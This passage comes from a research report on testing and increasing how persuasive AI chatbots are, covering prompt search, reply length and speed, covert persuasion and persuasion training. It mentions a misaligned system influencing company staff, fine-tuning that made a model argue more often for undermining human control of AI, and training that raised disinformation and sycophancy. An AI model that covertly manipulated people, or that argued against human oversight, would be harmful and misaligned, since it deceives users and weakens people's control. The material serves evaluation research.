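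An instruction can also limit a model that would otherwise promote conspiracy theories when asked. In a third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate arguments. Its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points. In about 15% of conversations it no longer promoted the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. When it did promote the theory, it raised belief by roughly 7.6 points, about 64% of its earlier effect. So about 3 of the 7.3 points lost came from conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory, and about 4 came from weaker persuasion in the rest. The instruction had no clear effect on the model's ability to argue against conspiracy theories.

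Testers should record both the average effect and how often the model attempts the task, because a prompt the model refuses needs a different remedy from one that produces weak arguments.

### Searching for a better prompt

The 2025 experiments tried only one prompt for each strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour. A strategy that did badly might do better if worded differently, so a search should include several versions of each promising strategy.

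It should also vary the substance of the instruction:

- *The kind of evidence.* Statistics, examples and answers to a person's objections may all count as claims but persuade differently, as the contrast between the norms and debate prompts suggests.
- *The order.* A model could ask two questions before presenting its evidence, which would combine part of deep canvassing with the information strategy.
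- *The model's freedom.* Testers can fix one strategy, let the model choose, or tell it to start with facts and change course if they fail.
- *The limits on honesty.* A prompt that permits invented evidence and one that forbids it may have quite different ceilings, and an actor who cares about their reputation may be able to use only the second.

Testers need to repeat the search when the model changes. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model using a persuasion prompt and 60 issues from the 2025 experiments. The newer model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in 2025. The comparison is rough because the earlier average covers many prompts and some very small models, but it suggests that an old prompt can produce many more claims per message with a new model.

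A list of strategies drawn from research on people is a sensible starting point, and it did include the information strategy. But that research reflects what human persuaders can do, and the best prompt for an AI may ask for something no person could do. A canvasser can't recall 25 relevant facts on any of 700 issues during a nine-minute conversation, for example, so researchers had little reason to study that style of persuasion. Some strategies also suit people better than models, such as sharing personal experiences, which a model doesn't have.

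The main obstacle to a wider search is the number of participants. In the third study, each prompt had about 2,300 conversations, and the difference between two prompts had a standard error of 0.47 points. This implies that final opinions varied with a standard deviation of about 16 points once the first rating was taken into account. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point between two prompts, at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need

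> conversations per prompt ≈ 2 × (2.8 × 16 ÷ 1)² ≈ 4,000

Paying participants £12 an hour for nine-minute conversations would cost £7,200 per prompt, or £144,000 for twenty prompts. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take only a quarter as many conversations. A practical search would therefore start with many prompts and small samples, drop the prompts that do clearly worse, and compare the rest on new participants.

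Cheaper substitutes for human participants can mislead. Counting claims requires only transcripts, but in the third study it would have ranked the norms prompt well above the plain instruction, even though the norms prompt was less persuasive. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with an AI playing the participant, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of responses under explicit steering and 22.3% with only a hidden goal, more than twice the rates with real people. The simulation ranked the two prompts correctly by how often they produced these tactics, but that ranking was a poor guide to their effect on people's opinions, which the simulation did not measure.

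## Setting the format, length and speed of the conversation

Besides writing the prompt, which affects what a model argues, testers decide whether it sends one message or holds a conversation, how long its replies are, and whether they appear instantly or after a pause. These choices can change the measured effect by three or four percentage points, about as much as switching to a far larger model.

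### One message or a conversation

In two of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 pp, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.94 pp more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 pp, and a conversation moved it by 3.60 pp more.

Across all the models in those experiments, using ten times as much computation to train a model was associated with 1.59 pp more persuasion. Replacing the message with a conversation therefore added about as much persuasion as a hundredfold increase in training computation.

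The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the back-and-forth, because people who had a conversation also read more text and spent longer on the subject. The second experiment in *Just the Facts* used a single message better matched to its reader. Participants first wrote down why they believed a conspiracy theory, and GPT-5.2 answered those reasons in one message. Belief fell by 10.3 points more than in a control group, compared with 13.1 points for a full dialogue. The message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%), while the 200-word messages in the 2025 experiments had about two thirds. Someone who can send only one message may lose fairly little persuasive effect if they know the reader's reasons, though finding those out usually takes a conversation or a survey.

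Other studies found no clear advantage for conversation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that interacting with an AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial in which a chatbot did not detectably outperform one AI-written message, although people spent much longer with the chatbot. The chatbot used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. This method resembles deep canvassing, the weakest of the eight strategies in the 2025 experiments, so the choice of strategy may have hidden a benefit of conversation.

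Most such comparisons are also too small to be conclusive. With about 350 people per group, *Just the Facts* had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 points, which is larger than either gap in the 2025 experiments. In the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, only four of the 12 effects came from interactive conversations. Single messages did worse by 0.05 standard deviations, but the interval ran from 0.20 worse to 0.10 better. On a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a range from 5 points worse to 2.5 points better. The 2025 experiments remain the stronger evidence, and a tester who wants to estimate how persuasive a system can be at most should use a conversation.

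### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with expert humans also shows how much length and speed matter. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, participants discussed a position on British policy by text with a person or an AI, without being told which. Conversations ran for 2 to 10 turns, with a median of 6 turns and 14 minutes.

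The human persuaders included 132 ordinary survey workers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research time and a chance to win £1,000. Given only the information prompt, the AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for the survey workers.

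The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added an AI whose replies had to roughly match the debaters' in length and speed.

The delay was simple to add: the software drew waiting times at random around a target of 92 seconds. Length was harder, because models given a word limit followed it only loosely. The team corrected for this by resetting each model's target every day:

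> next target = (debaters' average − p × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters average 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. This matches the model's average to the debaters' over the whole experiment, though individual messages can be longer or shorter than a debater's.

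The table shows the results. The coached debaters had taken part in the first experiment and then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 pp |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 pp |
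| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |

The restriction reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), or about 30%, making it about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

It also cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Claims fell by two thirds and persuasion by less than a third, so the AI's first dozen claims seem to have done most of the work. Dividing the lost persuasion by the lost claims gives

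> 4.2 pp ÷ 25 claims ≈ 0.17 pp per claim

which is close to the 0.16 pp per claim from the third experiment of 2025. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, persuasion closely followed the logarithm of the number of claims (R² = 0.89). On a logarithmic curve, every doubling adds the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling was worth roughly 2.6 pp.

Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Under the restriction, their scores for the strength of the AI's arguments and for how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Scores for feeling understood and for enjoying the conversation fell by only 6 or 7.

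The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The delay alone would add about nine minutes of waiting to a six-turn conversation, which might bore people or give them time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's usual long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to argue back. Separating the two causes would take four groups: long and fast, long and slow, short and fast, and short and slow.

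### What a length limit does to an estimate

Limiting message length makes AI and human persuaders easier to compare, and it suits a study of text messages or social media posts. But the result is a ceiling only for that format, and it may be far below what the same model could do in an open chat. If the 2026 team had tested only the restricted AI, they would have estimated AI's effect at about 9.7 pp instead of 13.9 pp, and concluded that AI is only as persuasive as well-coached champion debaters.

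A tight word limit probably also hides differences between prompts. Asking a model for facts makes it produce more claims, but 55 words per reply leaves little room for them. Testers who choose a prompt under such a limit could therefore pick the wrong one for longer conversations.

Milder length limits may reduce persuasion only slightly, if at all. In one condition of its first experiment, *Just the Facts* asked the AI to be as brief as it could while still persuading. The AI's output fell from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, or from about 410 words per message to about 200, and it made about a third fewer claims. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 2.7 points *more* than with the usual long replies, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. A model can fit its best arguments into 200 words but may have to drop some of them at 55. The two experiments don't establish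 at what length persuasion starts to suffer, because this one also covered a different subject and its model replied without an artificial delay.

Longer replies are not necessarily more persuasive. The models averaged 294 words per reply without a length limit, and the team did not search for the most persuasive length. Six such replies take more than seven minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute, and readers might lose interest in much longer ones.

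A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud at 150 words a minute, and few people would sit through several of those in a conversation. A voice assistant may therefore lose some of the persuasive advantage of longer replies, although a voice could help in other ways. The 2026 experiments used only text.

Testers should vary the length when searching for the system's maximum persuasiveness. They should report the average words per reply, the delay and the number of turns that participants actually experienced, not just the limit given to the model, because models don't reliably keep to it.

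### Changing actions instead of opinions

In the fourth of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked for a median of 10 minutes before deciding how much of their £1 bonus to give. The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, and the canvassers by 6.6. The share of participants who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more.

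The AI's strategy was to give facts about what a donation achieves. The researchers took this strategy from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which used eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

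In the second of two experiments, conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points on average. Presenting facts about the issue, the best approach for changing opinions, raised it by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from a prompt that let the model combine all the other strategies, including helping people plan when to act and asking for small commitments first. Across the eight strategies, the effect on support for the petition was almost unrelated to the effect on signing (r = 0.18). The first experiment gave a similar result across 15 combinations of model and prompt (r = 0.05). With so few combinations, a moderate correlation remains possible.

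Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but produced signatures mainly among those who already had. An actor who wants signatures or donations might therefore do best by approaching sympathisers, even though their opinions have little room to change.

Neither study shows how a length limit would affect an AI's ability to prompt action. The donation experiment had no restricted AI, so part of the AI's lead could reflect longer and faster replies. If issue facts matter less for action than for attitudes, a length limit might reduce the AI's effect on action less, and an actor confined to short messages might have more success raising money than changing minds. Testing this would require restricting the AI in the same way and measuring donations.

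### Actors who can't hold people's attention

All these effects apply to people who have the conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps: people must receive a message before they can accept it. For an actor who approaches a whole population, this means roughly

> average effect on everyone approached = share who take part × effect on those who take part

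A less persuasive format can have a larger total effect if more people take part. In the GPT-4.5 results, the effect was 6.9 pp for a message and 10.5 pp for a conversation. If 30% of the people approached would read the message, the conversation has a larger total effect only if at least 20% would hold one. This assumes that those who agree are as persuadable as survey volunteers, which may overstate the effect of either format.

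The 14-minute median in the 2026 experiments is probably longer than an AI needs, because it includes conversations with humans, who took a minute and a half per reply. The AI conversations in the 2025 experiments averaged nine minutes, and those about petitions averaged seven. Aldahoul and colleagues found a substantial effect after three-minute chats with models instructed to argue a side. An actor with only a few minutes of someone's time would most likely use short, fast replies, but the test of human length and speed did not include that combination. The nearest figure is the 9.7 pp for short, slow replies. It might be too low because participants had to wait for replies, or too high for someone who leaves after two turns.

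Keeping people in a conversation for a few minutes is still hard outside a paid survey. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI's laboratory success carrying over to the real world, even though any campaign can use the technology. Limited attention would explain the lack of evidence, but a covert campaign could also have some effect that no one notices.

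### Actors who must stay hidden

A covert persuader might avoid the problem of attention by using conversations people already have. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

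Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the covert argument produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. These two figures are changes in the share of people giving an answer, so they can't be compared directly with the 13.9 pp on the 0–100 scale.

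The covert result depends on how often the policy came up as well as on how well the chatbot argued. People mostly ask chatbots for help with other things, and if a chatbot keeps raising an economic policy, they soon notice that it is trying to persuade them. The open conversation also came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade.

Other evidence suggests that hiding the intent to persuade makes little difference by itself once a conversation is about the right subject. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds reduced its effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval that included zero. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a model with a hidden goal changed many people's minds on policy when the researchers had set the topic. The main disadvantage for a model with a hidden goal may therefore be that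 it has to wait for the subject to come up.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is a good argument about general-purpose assistants and mass opinion, but it applies less to a service whose users come to discuss politics, or to a misaligned system that a company's staff consult about the decision it is trying to influence. In those cases people raise the subject themselves, so the ceiling for open conversation is the more relevant figure.

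Some actors need to hide that the persuader is an AI. A chatbot that poses as a person has to write like one, so the restricted AI in the 2026 experiments is a reasonable model for it. Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted version, and it was 4.2 pp less persuasive. Believing that the chatbot is human may also make people harder to persuade. In studies that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, all participants talked with a language model about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed their partner was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which would make arguing with it seem pointless. People might resist more on subjects they care about, but on this evidence an actor gains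 little by passing an AI off as human unless the target audience would refuse to talk to a machine.

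## Training a model to persuade

Anyone who can adjust a model's parameters, and not just its prompts or message formats, can train it to persuade. Researchers have tried three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of replies in which one was more persuasive. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own replies, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

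All of these are kinds of post-training, which also includes the general training developers use to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. General training can also change how persuasive a model is, even if nobody intends it to.

### Imitating successful conversations

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. SFT adjusts the parameters so that the replies in the examples become more probable. It minimises

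> SFT loss = − average over examples of [sum over tokens of log p(token | everything before it)]

Nothing in this formula measures persuasion. Whatever the model learns about persuasion has to come from the choice of examples.

Hackenburg and colleagues chose theirs from the first of the 2025 experiments. They dropped all conversations with six small models that had persuaded people less than a single written message from GPT-4o did. For the rest, they fitted a regression that predicted each participant's final opinion from their first opinion, how sure they were of it, the issue, its importance to them, and characteristics such as age, education and party. They then calculated

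> residual = actual final opinion − predicted final opinion

If the regression predicted that someone would finish at 55 and they finished at 80, their residual is +25. The team kept the quarter of conversations with the largest positive residuals, which came to 10,302. They used 9,270 of these for training and the rest to check the training.

They trained two Llama 3.1 models on these conversations, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Both models already had general training in conversation. In the second study, SFT raised the persuasive effect by 0.26 pp (p = 0.23), compared with an effect of 7.3 pp without persuasion training. The p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.7 pp. Roughly 19,000 people talked with one of these models, half of them with a version that had SFT, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the result. The models did learn something from the examples,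 since their share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 pp.

One likely explanation is noise in the labels. A large residual may mean that the conversation was unusually persuasive, or that the participant was unusually easy to persuade, or that they moved the slider carelessly the first time. Final opinions in these experiments varied with a standard deviation of about 16 points after adjustment for first opinions. Suppose that the conversations themselves differed in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 3 points. The top quarter of a normal distribution lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen conversations would beat their predictions by about 20 points. But only a small part of that would be due to the conversations:

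> true advantage of the chosen conversations ≈ 1.27 × 16 × (3² ÷ 16²) ≈ 0.7 pp

Even a model that imitated the chosen examples perfectly would gain only 0.7 pp, which is about the largest gain consistent with the experiment. If conversations differed by 5 points instead of 3, the gain would be 2 pp, which the experiment rules out. The null result may therefore reflect this way of choosing examples more than SFT in general. The data contained a usable signal, because a reward model trained on conversations from the same study made these two models more persuasive.

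The prompts could also have affected the comparison. The published design lists the eight strategy prompts for the conversations without SFT, but none for the conversations with SFT. If the SFT models received only a general instruction to persuade, they were at a small disadvantage, since the eight prompts were on average only about 0.3 percentage points better than that instruction.

### Learning from pairs of arguments

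Preference optimisation uses information that SFT ignores, namely which arguments did badly. Write π for the probability that the model gives to a text during training, and π₀ for the probability that it gave before training. For each pair of arguments, define

> h = log [π(winner) ÷ π₀(winner)] − log [π(loser) ÷ π₀(loser)]

This is zero at the start and grows as the winning argument becomes more probable relative to the losing one. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), keeps favouring a larger h, though with less and less force. A variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO) aims at a fixed value instead:

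> IPO loss = average over pairs of (h − 1 ÷ 2τ)²

With τ = 0.5, the target for h is 1. Training then raises the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's until it is about 2.7 times its starting value. A fixed target makes the model less likely to overfit to a small number of pairs.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested both SFT and IPO on people. They began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that seldom refused requests, and trained it in three stages:

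1. SFT on web pages that promote conspiracy theories.
2. SFT on claims and arguments for them, from a persuasion dataset that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024.
3. IPO on pairs of arguments from the same dataset. Both arguments in a pair concerned the same claim, but one had moved readers' ratings clearly further.

The team then randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Each person read ten texts on divisive questions, such as whether to expand the Supreme Court, and rated their agreement before and after each one. Every model-written text drew on personal data about the reader. The table gives the average change in points on the study's own scale, not in percentage points.

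| Source of the texts | Participants | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Model after conspiracy SFT | 164 | 0.103 |
| Model after persuasion SFT | 175 | 0.178 |
| Model after preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Supervised fine-tuning for persuasion increased the change by about three quarters over the previous stage (d = 0.30, in standard deviations). Preference optimisation added almost nothing (d = 0.03).

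With about 175 people per group, the 95% interval for that second figure runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so the study can't rule out a gain more than half the size of SFT's. Dalmiere and colleagues warn that they have not shown the two versions to be equally persuasive. They also point out that both stages drew on the same dataset, which may have left IPO with little to add.

Even with a persuasive prompt and the same personal data, GPT-4 did no better (d = −0.01) than the neutral text, a single sentence stating the claim. This is surprising, because a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points in the 2025 experiments. It also conflicts with a supplementary regression in the same paper, in which GPT-4 outperformed the neutral text among people with low, medium and high initial agreement. With random assignment, the averages and the regression are unlikely to both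 be right. The study was also not preregistered, which the researchers describe as an oversight, so it is only weak evidence that GPT-4 can't persuade.

### Why the two studies may disagree

SFT gave no clear gain in one study and a moderate one in the other. Part of this difference comes from the units. Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's change over ten issues before calculating d, which shrinks the standard deviation and so inflates d. If a person's ten changes were unrelated, d = 0.30 would correspond to about 0.09 for a single issue, or about 1.5 pp with the 16-point standard deviation of the 2025 experiments. This estimate is rough, but it exceeds 0.7 pp, the largest gain consistent with the larger study's results, so the units can't account for the whole difference.

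The starting models probably matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues compared SFT with a model that could already hold a conversation and was instructed to persuade. The other study compared SFT with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites. Teaching that model to write a clear argument for a given claim could easily improve it, but the models in the 2025 study could already do this.

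For the second training stage, Dalmiere and colleagues used the dataset's claims and arguments in general, not just the arguments that had persuaded readers most. This is another reason to think the gain is more likely to come from learning to argue competently than from learning which arguments work best.

The format may also have contributed. Training a model to turn claims into arguments prepares it well to write a single text on a claim. In a conversation, the model has to answer objections it has never seen, and transcripts of other people's conversations prepare it less directly for this.

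The estimated gain of d = 0.30 is imprecise because it comes from comparing groups of 175 and 164 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.51, so the true gain could be much smaller.

On this evidence, SFT can help a model that argues badly, but there is little sign that it helps one that already follows a good persuasion prompt. Anyone estimating how persuasive a model can be made should therefore compare the trained model with the best prompted version of the same model. Otherwise they may attribute to training a gain that a few sentences of instructions would have produced.

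### Cheaper sources of feedback

Measuring opinion change is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitute labels, such as behaviour on social media. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, Singh and colleagues (2024) searched 180 million promotional tweets and found 1.57 million pairs that the same account had posted at about the same time, with similar content but very different numbers of likes. These labels come from real people and cost almost nothing, but a like shows that someone enjoyed or agreed with a tweet, not that it changed their mind.

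A second substitute is a simulated listener, another language model that plays the person to be persuaded. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used simulated listeners for preference optimisation. The persuading models argued for false claims, such as that a German writer had worked in Paris when he had worked in Munich. Each model tried several of eleven psychological strategies, such as repetition or appeals to authority. If the listener accepted the false claim after one message and rejected it after another, the two messages became a training pair for DPO.

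The gains from training were small and uneven. When the researchers named no strategy, the success rate rose from 29.0% to 30.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 68.1% to 69.6% for Falcon 3 7B, but fell from 44.4% to 40.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When they named a strategy, Llama improved in every case, by as much as 12.7 points for flattery. After training, Qwen did worse under eight of the twelve instructions. No people took part, so these figures measure how often one language model persuaded another.

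### Rewarding the model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the measure of success enters the objective directly:

> maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The second term penalises the model for writing too differently from how it wrote before training, which helps keep its text readable. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it can in principle discover strategies that are not in any example.

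A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. If four conversations earn rewards of 3, 1, −1 and −3, the average is 0, so training makes the behaviour in the first two more likely and the behaviour in the last two less likely.

Few researchers have applied RL to persuasion. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised persuasion, cites two papers that do. One is by Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, to argue for claims from debate websites and similar sources. The listener was Llama 3.1 8B, which chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The reward was the improvement in that position:

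> reward = listener's position after the message − position expected from its prior beliefs

Over three rounds of argument, training raised the average improvement from 0.21 to 0.38 points, a difference of about 3% of the scale's range. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 achieved 1.27 points without this training. With a single message, the trained model achieved only 0.03 points.

Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read 149 transcripts and judge whether the simulated listener had changed its position reasonably. These readers judged that it mostly had. Nobody tested whether the trained model had become better at persuading people.

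The results also depended heavily on the choice of listener. The *untrained* 3B model moved Llama 3.1 8B by 0.21 points, but it moved Mistral 7B, another small model, by 1.34. Replacing the listener changed the result more than six times as much as the training did. The trained model also improved against two listeners that weren't used in its training, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener. But success with three language models doesn't rule out the possibility that it exploits weaknesses that language models share and people lack.

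A more elaborate system appeared in October 2026. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, address a difficulty with long conversations: a reward that arrives only at the end doesn't tell the model which of its messages helped. Their simulated listener has a hidden psychological profile, for instance someone who resists pressure however good the argument. After each turn, the software asks the listener three yes-or-no questions that the persuader never sees. They cover whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is being persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal. The software reads off the probabilities of the answers:

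> belief = average over the three questions of [p(yes) − p(no)]
>
> reward for the turn = (belief after the turn − belief before it) ÷ 2

If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.4 to 0.6 on all three questions, while "no" falls from 0.6 to 0.4, belief rises from −0.2 to 0.2 and the reward for the turn is 0.2. The reward for the listener's final decision ranges from −3 for a rejection to +3 for full acceptance, and a second language model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for strategy.

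With this training, a 4-billion-parameter model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. The best version that learned only from final results reached 35.8%, and the best of five untrained models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%.

This result doesn't show that a tiny model persuades people twice as well as a commercial one, because the trained model had practised on the same simulated listener used in the test and the others had not. Liu and colleagues report that outright rejections were rare for every model, at 4% to 11%. The models differed in how many conversations ended without a decision. Under the simulator's rules, the listener checks whether the persuader has made a concrete request before it considers whether its worries have been resolved, and an undecided conversation loses the persuader a point. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning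 to ask for a decision, which is useful in sales but wouldn't necessarily move anyone's opinion on a 0–100 scale.

*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) adds a reward meant to discourage agreement that the listener soon takes back. After the model was trained with this reward, fewer simulated donors withdrew their promises. This experiment also used simulated users, and the paper leaves testing with real users to future work.

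### Persuasion as a side effect

The largest gain that Hackenburg and colleagues attributed to post-training was 3.50 pp, and it came from OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between the August 2024 and March 2025 releases. This was about thirteen times the estimated gain from their own SFT and slightly more than the 3.19 pp they would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computation.

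The later release's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not published the training details, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training raised persuasiveness or whether anyone at the company noticed. Other tests might not reveal such a change. Size was a poor guide to persuasiveness among the commercial models in these experiments. The March 2025 GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

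Training can also affect how readily a model tries to persuade. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims. The arguments came from the Anthropic dataset that Dalmiere and colleagues used, with its 280 deceptive arguments removed. Chang and colleagues then tested the model in conversations where a simulated user doubted a claim, without instructing the model to persuade. An AI judge recorded how often the model's first reply argued for the claim.

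| Kind of claim | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

The original model tended to give both sides. The fine-tuned model more often took a position and defended it, even on subjects very different from its training examples. Training a shopping assistant to recommend products could change its behaviour on other subjects in a similar way.

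The experiment tested one small model and counted its attempts to persuade, not whether they would have changed anyone's mind. The count also leaves out arguments against a claim, so it may understate how argumentative the model became. The figure for harmful acts is the most alarming but also the least certain, because 4% would be only about four claims if the test's 600 claims were spread evenly over its six categories. Still, a company that relied on the original model's tendency not to make such attempts would have to test again after this kind of fine-tuning.

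Commercial competition could push models in the same direction. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them, and the model learned to imitate the winning message. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict what the audience had said about each message.

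This is close to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in the 2025 experiments, but with less noisy labels, because each message competed with another on the same subject before the same twenty judges. Differences between issues and people therefore mostly cancelled out. In this second version, the trained Llama model won about 55% of election contests against the original model, and the trained Qwen model won about 57.5% of social media contests.

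El and Zou also tested Llama's product descriptions on real people. Participants compared descriptions written before and after training and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is very unlikely to be chance. So at least some of what a model learns from a simulated audience can carry over to people. But choosing between two advertisements is an easier test than changing someone's opinion, and El and Zou did not repeat the test for elections or social media.

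Training that made the models more successful usually also made them more deceptive, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. According to an AI judge, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and the share for Llama's campaign messages rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. However, the share for Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

Most chatbots also learn from user approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce replies they prefer. Chang and colleagues cite research showing that this can make models sycophantic, meaning they agree with users too readily. Sycophancy by itself should make a model less likely to change anyone's mind. But people may also give high ratings to replies that teach them something or argue well, and in the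 2025 experiments participants reported learning most under the prompts that persuaded them most. Training on approval could therefore increase both persuasiveness and sycophancy. None of these studies isolates that effect, which would require testing the same model on people before and after this training.

### Reinforcement learning on real opinions

The most important gap is that no published study appears to have trained a leading model by large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) on measured changes in people's opinions. The work from late 2026 doesn't fill this gap, because Liu and colleagues used a small model and a simulated listener, while Dalmiere and colleagues used human data but no RL.

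It wouldn't be impossibly expensive. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,800 scenarios, with four attempts at each and two passes through the set:

> 1,800 × 4 × 2 = 14,400 conversations

With real participants talking for nine minutes each at £12 an hour, that would cost about £26,000. But the results would be noisy, because each update to the model used 64 conversations. If opinions vary between people with a standard deviation of 16 points, the average for a group that size has a standard error of 2 points, nearly as large as the effect of many persuasion techniques. Using 1,600 conversations per update would reduce the standard error to 0.4 points, but the 225 updates would then need 360,000 conversations and cost about £650,000. A real run might need more or fewer conversations, since this estimate ignores the gains from better statistical methods and the greater demands of a larger model.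 A government or a large company could afford this, but most university researchers could not.

A cheaper design would first train a reward model on human data and then use its scores as the reward for RL. Hackenburg and colleagues trained such a reward model but used it only to choose between finished replies. RL would instead use the scores to update the model that writes the replies, which could make it more persuasive. There is also a greater risk that the model might learn to write replies that score highly without persuading anyone, so testers would need to check the result on new participants.

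The 15.9 pp ceiling from the 2025 experiments therefore does not include any RL on the persuading model itself. How much RL would add is unknown, and the results with simulated listeners depend too much on the simulator to provide an estimate.

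## Choosing messages with a reward model

The reward model in the 2025 experiments picked the most promising of several draft replies at each turn. This method is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of drafts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as simple and usable with almost any model. For persuasion, the difficult part is obtaining a reward model that predicts people's reactions.

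### From conversations to scores

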